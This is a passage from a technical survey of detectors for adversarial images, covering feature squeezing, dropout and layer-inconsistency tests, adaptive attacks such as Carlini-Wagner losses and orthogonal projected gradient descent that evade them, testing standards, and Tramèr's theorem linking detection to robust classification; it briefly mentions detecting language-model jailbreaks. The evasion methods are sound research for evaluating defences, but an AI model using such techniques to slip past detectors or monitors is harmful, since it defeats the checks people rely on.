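Ma and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0, where κ is the lead the attacker requires for the wrong class. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) raised κ and trained a separate detector for each value, using examples from the same attack at that κ. On CIFAR-10, the detectors caught 89% of attacks at κ = 0, 65% at κ = 10, 43% at κ = 20 and 40% at κ = 40. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detectors.

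A single detector trained on all values of κ caught between 42% and 45% of the attacks at every setting, which was worse than the separate detectors at κ = 0 and barely better at high κ. With separate detectors, the AUC fell from 99% to 83% as κ rose, a less sharp drop than in the detection rate. A different threshold might therefore catch more of the high-confidence attacks, but with more false alarms.

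Lu and colleagues also tried an elastic-net attack, which penalises L1 as well as L2 distance. Even at κ = 0, 57% of the examples from one version evaded a detector trained on that attack. In a transfer test on MNIST, they made Carlini-Wagner examples at κ = 40 on a different network. The classifier labelled only 5% of these correctly, and the detector caught 36%.

However, attacks that go far past the decision boundary can still be detected. Feinman and colleagues ran an iterative gradient attack for a fixed number of steps, well beyond the point where the label changed. On CIFAR-10, 99% of the resulting images had a lower density than their originals. Ma and colleagues also detected this kind of attack almost perfectly using local dimensionality. This may be because the iterative attack, unlike Carlini-Wagner, doesn't minimize the size of its perturbation. Its average L2 distortion was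 2.14, compared with 0.48 when it stopped at the first wrong label.

### Whether the prediction survives a small change

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, built a detector on the fact that a slight disturbance can restore the correct label when an attack stops just past the decision boundary. They simplify the image, for example by reducing the number of possible colours or by smoothing it, and run the classifier on both versions. The score is

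score(x) = Σᵢ | Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(squeezed x) |

where Fᵢ is the probability of class i. It runs from 0, if the two predictions are identical, to 2, if the network is certain of one class before squeezing and of another afterwards.

Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one leads by 8 logits on the clean image. Suppose also that squeezing cancels half of a perturbation's effect on this lead and changes nothing else. To reach κ = 0, the attack must lower the lead by 8. Squeezing then restores 4, which brings back the correct label. To reach κ = 20, the attack must lower the lead by 28. Squeezing then restores 14, which still leaves the wrong class 6 ahead.

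| Image | Correct class's lead before | Lead after | Wrong class's probability before | Probability after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 8 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0 |
| Attack, κ = 0 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 1.8% | 0.96 |
| Attack, κ = 4 | −4 | 2 | 98.2% | 11.9% | 1.73 |
| Attack, κ = 20 | −20 | −6 | almost 100% | 99.8% | 0.005 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches the attacks at κ = 0 and κ = 4 and misses the one at κ = 20. As κ increases, the score first rises and then falls. It rises because a network that gave the wrong class a higher probability has more probability to shift when the label changes back. The attack at κ = 20 needs a larger perturbation, 3.5 times the size needed at κ = 0 if the network is linear.

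Carlini and Wagner measured a similar increase in distortion on a real network. They replaced each pixel with the average of the 3×3 square around it, a blur that Li and Li had proposed. This restored the correct label for 80% of low-confidence adversarial examples. The examples needed about three times as much distortion to stay adversarial after blurring.

### Results for feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues used several squeezers. Colour reduction rounds each value to a coarser scale. On MNIST, they rounded every pixel to black or white, so a change of 0.3 has no effect on a pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes the isolated dots that L0 attacks leave. A third squeezer averages similar patches from different parts of the image. The detector compares the highest score from any squeezer with a threshold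 set using only clean images, so that at most 5% of them exceed it.

The detector caught 98.2% of successful attacks on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet. These averages depend on the mix of attacks. On CIFAR-10, six of the eleven attacks were versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the detector caught at least 98% of the examples from each. It caught only 55% of iterative gradient sign examples and 20.8% of fast gradient sign examples.

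*SpectralDefense* found almost the opposite ranking using pixel spectra. Large, regular perturbations are easy to detect in the pixels but hard for squeezing to undo, while small, precise ones are harder to detect there but easier to undo. A defender could combine the two kinds of detector to catch more of these attacks.

The Carlini-Wagner attacks in this test were also easy for squeezing to detect. Xu and colleagues chose attack settings that gave confident wrong labels, and the L2 examples on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence between 97% and 98%. With two classes, that is a lead of nearly 4 logits, close to the example above that scored 1.73. The attack at κ = 0 would score below their CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, even though squeezing changes its label back. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks also evade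 the detector with little visible distortion.

### Dropout and added noise

The dropout test, also by Feinman and colleagues, disturbs the network instead of the image. Its statistic is the variation in the predictions from run to run:

U(x) = (1/L) · Σ ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖ (1/L) · Σ F_r(x) ‖²

where L is the number of runs and F_r(x) is the list of class probabilities from one run. If every run gives the same prediction, U is 0. If half the runs are certain of one class and half of another, it is 0.5.

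Carlini and Wagner found that, with a threshold of 0.02, this test caught 96% of fast gradient sign and saliency map examples on MNIST at a false positive rate below 1%. When they used their own attack without adapting it to the detector, the test caught 75% of examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, making it one of the few early detectors to do better on CIFAR-10.

An attack that goes far past the boundary can reverse the result. When Feinman and colleagues ran the iterative attack for a fixed number of steps on CIFAR-10, only 4% of the adversarial images had a higher U than their originals, compared with at least 75% for the other attacks. Ma and colleagues trained a dropout detector on one-step gradient attacks and tested it on the long iterative attack, where its AUC was 2.65%. Training it on the iterative attack itself raised the AUC to 97.3%. The statistic still separated the two groups,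 but the adversarial images now had unusually low values, so a detector that flags only high values would miss them.

Feinman and colleagues combined density and dropout so that each would catch images the other missed. Density catches images that lie far from the training images of the predicted class, and dropout catches images near a decision boundary. The combined detector had an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10, averaged over several attacks and with randomly noisy images counted as harmless. An adversarial image that lies close to the wrong class's training images and far from any boundary could pass both tests.

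Adding random noise to the image is another way to look for instability. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies this to medical scans, with noise of a few percent. The noise is small compared with the image but large compared with the perturbation. It should barely change the prediction for a clean scan, but move the prediction for an attacked one back towards the original class.

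In a linear classifier, noise has no average effect on the score, so an image on the boundary would end up on either side equally often. Its label would be unstable but would not tend to return to the correct class. A real network's tendency to return to the correct class therefore has to come from its curved boundaries. In both kinds of classifier, noise does not change the label if the predicted class's score is far enough ahead of the others.

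### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors mostly refine these ideas. *GraphRectify* (2026) transfers a detector built on one network's hidden layers to a different network. *NeuroTrace* (2026) uses a graph of how activations pass between layers to capture dependencies that a detector reading one layer at a time would miss. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to language models to flag jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and finds that it works on several types.

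*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) tests stability by sliding a mask across the image and measuring the entropy of the classifier's confidence as the mask covers different parts. This entropy is higher for adversarial images. *GapAttack* (2026) measures stability in ImageBind, a model that turns images, text and sound into comparable lists of numbers called embeddings. After JPEG compression, a clean input's embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to its embedding before compression (1 means the same direction). For inputs altered by two attacks that weren't designed to pass this test, the similarity was about 0.5.

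*A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas, 2025) reports the most extensive results. Its detector combines a check for typical activations with a stability test. One network receives the original image, and a copy retrained on compressed images receives a compressed version. For each network, the detector makes several noisy copies of the input and measures how far their last-layer features are from those of each class. It flags the image if the two sets of distances differ by more than a threshold.

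Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas tested seven attacks: fast gradient sign, projected gradient descent, the Square Attack, DeepFool, elastic-net, Carlini-Wagner and the saliency map attack. The detector flagged between 97% and 100% of the images from each, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and a 50-class subset of ImageNet. All of these attacks targeted only the classifier. They set the threshold so that every clean image passed, so the false positive rate on those images is zero by construction, and new images could trigger more alarms. Their comparison with earlier work is also misleading in places, because it sets their detection rates beside AUCs that Lee and colleagues reported for the Mahalanobis detector.

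On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged every fast gradient sign example, although the classifier still labelled 62.7% of them correctly. This detector therefore responds to the perturbation whether or not it causes an error. A defender may want to know about these failed attacks too.

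## Attacks that include the detector in their objective

An attacker who knows about a detector must change the image so that the classifier mislabels it and its detection statistic stays within the range the detector accepts.

The two-pixel classifier illustrates how much larger a change must be to evade a detector as well. Its label flips when 3a + 4b reaches 2, and the smallest L2 change that achieves this is (0.24, 0.32), with length 0.40. If a detector flags the image once the second pixel has moved by more than 0.2, the attacker can move the second pixel by 0.2 and the first by 0.4 instead. This flips the label, passes the detector and has length 0.45, an increase of 12%. If the detector allows no change in the second pixel, the first has to move by 0.67, an increase of 67%. The attacker cannot evade a detector that responds to the same combination of pixels as the classifier. For example,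 a detector that flags the image whenever 3a + 4b exceeds 1 catches every change that flips the label.

### Adding the detector to the Carlini-Wagner loss

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven papers. They kept the search from their L2 attack but changed the loss so that it is low only when the image is classified as the target label and passes the detector.

For a detector that is itself a network, they merge it with the classifier into a single function G, which has one extra class for "adversarial". With N ordinary classes,

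G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N

G(x)ᵢ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ for i = N + 1

where Z_F(x) holds the classifier's logits and Z_D(x) is the detector's output, which is positive when it flags the image. Suppose that the highest logit is 8. If Z_D is 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and beats every ordinary class. If Z_D is −0.5, the extra class scores 4 and the class with the logit of 8 wins. (This assumes that the highest logit is positive.) The attacker can now run the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on G. Once the target class has the highest score, the classifier gives the wrong label and the detector accepts the image.

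Multiplying by the highest logit keeps the extra class on the same scale as the others. G is then mostly linear, and a single value of c can work throughout the search. The detector by Grosse and colleagues doesn't need to be merged with the classifier, because the retrained network already has an eleventh class for the attack to avoid.

The kernel density detector compares an image's activations with those of training images, so Carlini and Wagner add a penalty for low density instead. The attack minimises

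‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ( f(x′) + max(−log K(x′) − m, 0) )

where f is the logit loss, K is the density and m is the median of −log K over the training images. The penalty vanishes once the adversarial image has a higher density than half of the training images. The logarithm matters for the search, because the density itself is almost flat far from the training images and leaves no slope to follow.

Carlini and Wagner run this attack in two phases. They first make an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector usually flags, and then add the penalty and continue from there. This lets them use a different c in each phase.

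### How much distortion the detectors added

The attacks produced adversarial examples that evaded the detectors, at these average L2 distortions:

| Detector | Dataset | Without detector | With detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh class (Grosse) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Separate network (Gong) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Blur (Li) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.05 | none |
| Dropout (Feinman) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
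| Kernel density (Feinman) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Hidden-layer network (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Dropout (Feinman) | CIFAR-10 | about 0.22 | 1.1 | about fivefold |

(Carlini and Wagner give only the fivefold increase for dropout on CIFAR-10, so the 0.22 is an estimate from that figure.)

On CIFAR-10, the trained detector networks by Gong and Grosse raised the distortion an attack needed by less than 5%. Blurring did not raise it at all, because averaging each 3×3 square amounts to adding one more layer at the start of the network, and the attacker can compute gradients through that layer. An attacker who ignored the blur needed three times the distortion.

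A distortion of 1.1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image still changes each value by only about five steps on an 8-bit scale. On MNIST, a distortion of 3.81 spread the same way changes each pixel by about 35 steps, much of it on a plain black background, and people begin to notice it.

The table omits the other four of the ten detectors for different reasons. The batch test and Li and Li's analysis of hidden layers had already failed against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Li and Li's full detector rejects an image if any layer's check fails, and it rejected 92% of clean MNIST and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images. An attacker can evade the test on late principal components by changing only the early ones.

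The remaining defence, by Bhagoji and colleagues, trains the classifier on the early components alone. Keeping 25 components made a simple network almost three times as hard to attack as keeping all 784. But an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was more accurate and even harder to attack, so the defence looked useful only in comparison with a weak baseline.

Keeping the trained detector secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half, attacked a network with an eleventh class trained on one half, and tested the resulting images on a network trained on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with an average distortion of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither network had a defence. For the kernel density detector, they gave the defender 95% of the training data and the attacker the other 5%. The attack worked as well as before, with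 no extra distortion.

### A failed attack on the dropout test

Carlini and Wagner first attacked the dropout test with the function G, using the variation in the predictions minus the threshold in place of the detector's output. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. If they had stopped there, they could have reported that the detector withstood most attacks from a fully informed attacker.

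The weakness lay in the loss. The test computes the variation from probabilities, not logits, so no single c works throughout the search.

Their replacement loss leaves the detection statistic out altogether. They draw K fixed copies of the network, each with a different random part switched off, and minimise the sum of the logit losses over all copies:

f_total(x′) = Σⱼ f_j(x′)

If every copy gives the target label, new random copies will probably give it too, and the variation will be small. This loss uses logits, so it is much easier to minimise. The attack succeeded 98% of the time.

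The defence does cause the larger distortion. The attacker does not know which parts of the network dropout will turn off when the detector runs, so the adversarial example has to work on versions of the network the attacker has never seen. This is similar to making an example that transfers between networks, and Carlini and Wagner found that transferable examples on CIFAR-10 need about four times the distortion of ordinary ones. They considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken.

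### A detector with two opposing tests

An attacker can pass a stability test by moving an image further past the decision boundary. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) adds a test that such images should fail.

The noise test adds random noise to the image and flags it if the class probabilities change too much. The proximity test runs a gradient attack on the image and flags it if changing the label takes too many steps. Clean images usually pass both, because random noise rarely changes their label but a gradient attack can change it in a few steps. An adversarial image just past the decision boundary tends to fail the noise test, and one deep inside the wrong class tends to fail the proximity test.

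Yu and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack whose loss adds four terms: one for the wrong label, one for stability under noise, and two for being a short step away from another class. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 0.1 per value, the detector caught at least 49% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 20%. Feature squeezing caught less than 1% of the attacks adapted to it.

The attack seemed unable to pass both tests at once. With small optimisation steps, the noise test alone caught 58.5% of attacks based on cross-entropy, and the proximity test (with a chosen target class) caught 20.5%. With steps ten times larger, the rates were 6.6% and 72.4%. Results were weaker on CIFAR-10, where Yu and colleagues found that clean images did not reliably have the two properties.

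Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attributed the result to flaws in the attack. They doubted that any search could minimise four loss terms at once, and suspected that the term for the wrong label outweighed the others. They also found that the code for projected gradient descent did not take the sign of the gradient, so each step's length depended on the gradient's size. For cross-entropy, that size can be below 0.00001 when the network is confident and close to 1 when it is undecided. In one setting, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% with the logit difference, a much wider gap than usual.

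The detector's proximity test used the same kind of gradient step, so the number of steps was a poor measure of distance to the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have worked better with the standard version.

Their own attack has no combined loss. It makes a confident adversarial example x′ with 100 steps of ordinary projected gradient descent, then searches the straight line between it and the original image x:

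x_α = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

If an image on this line fails the noise test, the search moves towards x′. If it fails the proximity test, the search moves back towards x. If it fails both, the search restarts from a new x′. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial images.

So an adversarial image can have both properties at once, just as a clean image can. A decision boundary can be very close in one particular direction, yet random noise almost never reaches it because the noise spreads over thousands of directions.

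### Losses that aim at the wrong thing

Tramèr and colleagues examined the detector by Yu and colleagues along with twelve other defences, not all of them detectors. Almost all of the papers proposing these defences had included adaptive attacks, a great improvement on practice in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still found stronger attacks on all thirteen, using only known techniques.

The original adaptive attack on a detector by Yin and colleagues used a loss that could waste part of the permitted change to the image. The detector has one network for each class, trained adversarially. If the classifier labels an image "truck", the truck network must also give it a high enough score. The attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the wrong classes' networks. If the classifier labelled the image "truck" but the cat network gave the highest score, the attack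 raised the cat score, which did not help the image pass the detector.

Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class, perturbed the input to make the classifier predict it, and then raised the score of that class's detector. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. At a false positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. Doubling the number of steps and using ten random starting points lowered it by only one more percentage point, so they thought a much lower figure was unlikely. The defence was weaker than its designers had reported, but it had some effect.

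### Orthogonal projected gradient descent

The usual way to attack a classifier and a detector together is to minimise a weighted sum,

L(x′) + λ · g(x′)

where L is the classifier's loss for the target class, g is the detector's score and λ sets the balance. If λ is too high, the attack may make the image look extremely clean while the label stays correct. If λ is too low, the label changes but the detector flags the image. The best value can also change during the search. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call the resulting loss of efficiency "perturbation waste".

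They remove λ by working on one goal at a time. In the selective version of their attack, each step lowers the classifier's loss if the image does not yet have the target label, and the detector's score if it does. However, the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so a step towards one goal can undo progress on the other.

The orthogonal version removes the part of each step that would interfere. When the attack is working on the classifier, it follows

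∇L − ( ∇L · ∇g / ‖∇g‖² ) ∇g

which is at right angles to the detector's gradient. A small enough step in this direction leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. When the attack is working on the detector, L and g swap places.

In the two-pixel example, the ordinary attack ends at (0.24, 0.32), and the detector flags it because the second pixel has moved by more than 0.2. Moving only that pixel back by 0.12 would avoid detection but restore the correct label. The orthogonal step also moves the first pixel forward by 0.16, which keeps 3a + 4b at 2, so the attack stays on the decision boundary. It ends at (0.40, 0.20), where the label is wrong and the detector accepts the image.

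Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four published detectors. The honeypot detector trains deliberate weaknesses into the classifier and checks for attacks that exploit them. Dense layer analysis trains a second network on the classifier's activations. The sensitivity detector compares the classifier with a second one that is given a transformed image. The steganalysis detector checks for disturbed relations between neighbouring pixels. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the first three with both versions, using CIFAR-10. The steganalysis detector runs slowly, so they attacked it with the orthogonal version only, using ImageNet.

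An attack counts as successful if the image gets a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector accepts it. Where results exist for both versions, the table gives the better one.

| Detector | Success in original paper | ε = 0.01, 5% false positives | ε = 8/255, 5% false positives | ε = 8/255, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 86.5% |
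| Sensitivity | at most 9% | 93.1% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | 100% | 62% |

Even when the detectors reject half of all clean images, as in the last column, they miss most attacks. The steganalysis result comes from a re-implementation that uses a small network as its final stage, so it tests the features more than the original detector.

The selective version was sometimes stronger than the orthogonal one. Against dense layer analysis at ε = 0.01, the selective version succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal version 37.4%. A researcher who ran only the orthogonal attack would have concluded that this detector stopped most attacks of that size.

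### The layer-inconsistency detector

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) tests a newer detector against the orthogonal attack. The paper starts from the observation that a perturbation's effect often jumps at a few points in the network instead of growing evenly from layer to layer. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, at least one jump exceeded the normal range in 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of images with harmless changes such as cropping.

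Measuring such a jump directly requires the original image, which a detector does not have. Yun and colleagues therefore use two indirect scores. For the recovery score, they train small networks on clean images to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. The score combines the average size of the reconstruction errors with how strongly they are concentrated in a few layers:

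RT(x) = ( log m − H ) · log( average error )

where m is the number of reconstructed layers and H is the entropy of the errors, which is highest, at log m, when they are equal across layers.

The logit score covers the final layer, which has no later layer to reconstruct it from. The detector applies a few learned transformations to the image and compares the change in the prediction with the change in the hidden layers. The score is high if the prediction changes a lot while the hidden layers change little, particularly if the original prediction had low confidence.

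The detector uses clean images to convert each score to a standard normal scale, then adds the squares of the converted scores. An unusually low score therefore counts as much as an unusually high one, so an attacker cannot evade detection just by pushing both scores as low as possible.

The detector caught 99.3% of ordinary projected gradient descent attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with a false positive rate of 5%. The figures are much lower under the orthogonal attack. Robust accuracy in this table is the share of correctly classified images for which the attack fails, either because the label stays correct or because the detector flags the attacked image. BEYOND is an earlier detector that relies on a large additional network.

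| Detector | ε = 0.01, 5% false positives | ε = 8/255, 5% false positives | ε = 8/255, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer inconsistency | 75.40% | 33.70% | 80.77% |
| BEYOND | 88.38% | 13.80% | 48.20% |
| Dense layer analysis | 62.60% | 0% | 28.20% |
| Honeypot | 0% | 0% | 8.00% |
| Flagging images at random | 5% | 5% | 50% |

The last row is a baseline for judging the 80.77%. It is calculated for a classifier that the attack always fools, and shows that flagging half of all images at random would already score 50%. At the setting that scored 80.77%, the system with the layer-inconsistency detector accepts and correctly labels about 49% of clean images, compared with 92.5% for the classifier alone. This measure of robust accuracy ignores clean images that the detector wrongly rejects, so a detector that rejected every image would score 100%.

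The 33.70% is more meaningful, because at a false positive rate of 5% the system still handles 88.7% of clean images correctly. But that figure comes from one attack, and a stronger attack would lower it. Yun and colleagues found a stronger one by going back to a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the detector's score. They tried three weights and got average robust accuracies between 20.7% and 23.4%, so the older method beat the orthogonal attack despite the supposed difficulty with its weight, λ. With the strongest weight, results from the five runs had a standard deviation of eight points, so combining the best attack on each image from several runs might lower the figure further.

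Two other findings favour the detector. Under the orthogonal attack, using both scores roughly doubled robust accuracy from the 17% or so achieved with either score alone. On 1,000 successful adversarial examples, the direction that increased the error almost always raised the recovery score too, which suggests that the attacker's two goals conflict. But the conflict is local, and an attacker may be able to avoid it, as happened with Yu and colleagues' detector.

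The detector also scored 97.6% against a gradient-free attack. That attack queried only the classifier's output, so the result doesn't measure how well the detector works against attackers who try to evade it.

When the detector was combined with an adversarially trained classifier, robust accuracy under the weighted attack was above 93%. In a separate test with three such classifiers, it was between 74.6% and 83.1%. Part of this protection comes from the classifier, which resisted at most 55.9% of attacks on its own.

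Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, apply adversarial training to the detector and leave the classifier unchanged. The training images are optimised with the selective and orthogonal methods to fool both the classifier and the detector. They report that this significantly improved detection of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet for six detector designs. Metzen and colleagues tried the same basic idea with a weaker attack in 2017. In both cases, an attack unlike those used in training would be a harder test.

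### Standards for testing a detector

Carlini and Wagner recommend starting with the strongest known attack on the classifier. The fast gradient sign method and the saliency map attack are not enough, since most detectors that caught them failed against stronger attacks. Tramèr and colleagues would move all results from non-adaptive attacks to an appendix and devote the main evaluation to adaptive attacks.

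An adaptive attack should cover the whole system, including any processing of the image before it reaches the classifier. Some operations, such as rounding, have no useful gradient. For these, the attacker can run the real operation to compute the output and use a smooth approximation to compute the gradient, provided the approximation is close to the real operation. If the defence is random, the attacker should average gradients over many random draws. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a classifier that randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image. Averaging each gradient over 40 draws lowered the classifier's accuracy from 35% to 15%.

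The loss should be simple, and lowering it should always bring the attack closer to success. Targeted attacks can help, as they did against Yin and colleagues' detector. Tramèr and colleagues also suggest a loss that moves the image's activations towards those of a real image from another class. This works against many detectors because the adversarial image then resembles a clean one in the layers those detectors examine.

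No fixed list of attacks is enough to test a detector because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. AutoAttack cannot be run directly on many detectors, and it only partly broke two defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. Bryniarski and colleagues also warn against applying their method without adapting it to the defence. A fair evaluation therefore tries several attacks and counts an image as protected only if every attack on it fails. It also checks that using more steps and more starting points makes little difference to the results.

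Other researchers need to be able to repeat the test. Seven of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild those seven themselves. By 2020, code was available for all thirteen defences in the later study. Bryniarski and colleagues sent adversarial examples to the designers of the honeypot and dense layer detectors, who confirmed that the attacks worked.

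A result under attack is hard to interpret without the system's accuracy on clean images at the same threshold, and those images should include the ordinary variation the system will encounter in use. When Yun and colleagues set their threshold for a 5% false positive rate, the detector flagged 35% of clean images with added random noise and 79% of pixelated ones. Resetting the threshold on similar images brought both rates back to about 5%, but a higher threshold also makes the detector easier to evade.

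## Why robust detection is about as hard as robust classification

Even a careful evaluation can miss a strong attack. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a way to check a detector's claimed robustness without running an attack. It shows that a detector that works against every perturbation up to some size can be turned into a classifier that correctly labels inputs with any perturbation up to half that size. Researchers have tried for years to build such classifiers, and public rankings show how robust the best ones are. If a detector's reported results imply a far better classifier than anyone has built, the detector was probably not tested against a strong enough attack.

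The theorem relates robust accuracy to robust accuracy with detection. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Robust accuracy with detection applies to systems that can also reject inputs. It is the share of images for which the system labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each perturbed version. A system that rejects everything scores zero because it rejects the clean images.

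### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose that a detector has a robust accuracy with detection of 75% for perturbations up to ε. Tramèr's classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for any input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and return the label of x′. If there is none, guess.

This classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 75% for perturbations up to ε/2. To see why, take a clean image x on which the detector is robust, and let an attacker move it to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search cannot come back empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other input x′ instead, but by the triangle inequality

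d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is also within ε of x. The detector gives the correct label to everything it accepts within that distance, so the label of x′ is correct too. On clean images, the classifier is at least as accurate as the detector, because it copies every label the detector gives.

In a simple example of the construction, the inputs are points on a line, with a clean input of class A at 0 and a clean input of class B at 10. The detector accepts only inputs within 1 of either point and gives them that point's class. An attacker who starts at 0 has to reach 9 before the detector accepts the input and labels it B, so the detector is robust to any perturbation smaller than 9.

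With ε = 8, the search radius is 4. If an attacker moves the input from 0 to 4, the detector rejects it and the classifier searches between 0 and 8. The only accepted inputs there lie between 0 and 1, and all of them have the label A. With a radius of 4.5, the attacker can move the input to 4.5, and the classifier searches between 0 and 9. The detector accepts 9 as class B, so the search may return the wrong label. (Picking the closest accepted input would give 1, which has the right label. In this example, that rule works for any distance below 5.)

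### Turning a classifier into a detector

Tramèr also proves the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, the detector searches for an input within ε/2 of x̂ that the classifier labels differently from x̂. The detector rejects x̂ if such an input exists and otherwise returns the classifier's label.

Suppose this detector accepts a wrong label for some x̂ within ε of a clean image x. The classifier must then give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x̂, including the point halfway between x̂ and x. That point is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier is not robust on x.

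If a classifier on the line labels everything below 5 as A and everything else as B, a search radius of 4 gives a detector that rejects inputs between 1 and 9, as the original detector did.

In this direction, the detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust, so its accuracy on clean images can be as low as the classifier's robust accuracy. The proof also needs an image halfway between the original and the perturbed image. Such an image always exists under L1, L2 and L-infinity distances, but not under L0 when an odd number of pixels has changed. If three pixels differ, any image in between differs from one of the two in at least two pixels, which is more than half of three.

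The theorem has a parallel in coding theory. The simplest error-correcting code sends each bit three times, as 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the result is neither codeword, so the receiver can detect the error. To correct it, the receiver picks the nearest codeword. If 000 was sent, this works after one flip, since 010 is closest to 000, but fails after two, since 011 is closest to 111. The code can therefore detect two errors but correct only one, and in general a code can correct half as many errors as it can detect. In Tramèr's proof, clean images correspond to codewords and perturbations to noise.

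The theorem extends some known limits on robust classifiers to detectors. For certain tasks, any classifier that is accurate on clean inputs provably has a high error rate under perturbations of size ε. A detector for the same task must then have at least that error rate at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper prints ε/2 here, but the theorem gives 2ε.) Proofs that a robust classifier would take too long to find do not carry over, because the classifier built from a detector may be too slow to use.

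### What 14 detectors implied

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Few of the papers reported robust accuracy with detection, so he estimated it from the error rates they did report:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate + clean error)

The false negative rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector misses, and the clean error is the share of clean images that the classifier mislabels. A CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a false positive rate of 20%, a false negative rate of 19% and a clean error of 5%. Subtracting all three from 100% gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The true figure could be higher, because this subtraction counts an image twice if the classifier mislabels it and the detector also wrongly rejects it.

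The clearest case is a CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues. Their results amount to at least 75% robust accuracy with detection for L2 perturbations up to 2.9. By the theorem, this implies that some classifier has 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr could find, an adversarially trained network, scored 30% at that distance.

The table shows this case and eight detectors from earlier sections. The last column gives the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at half the detector's distance.

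| Detector | Dataset | Distance | Implied by detector's results | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L-infinity 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
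| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L-infinity 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | L-infinity 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a better classifier than the best one known. The other two, by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues, did not. Tramèr describes all twelve as far beyond the state of the art, which overstates the gap for a few of them. The gap is two points for Yu and colleagues, four for Grosse and colleagues, seven for Feinman and colleagues, and more than ten for the other nine.

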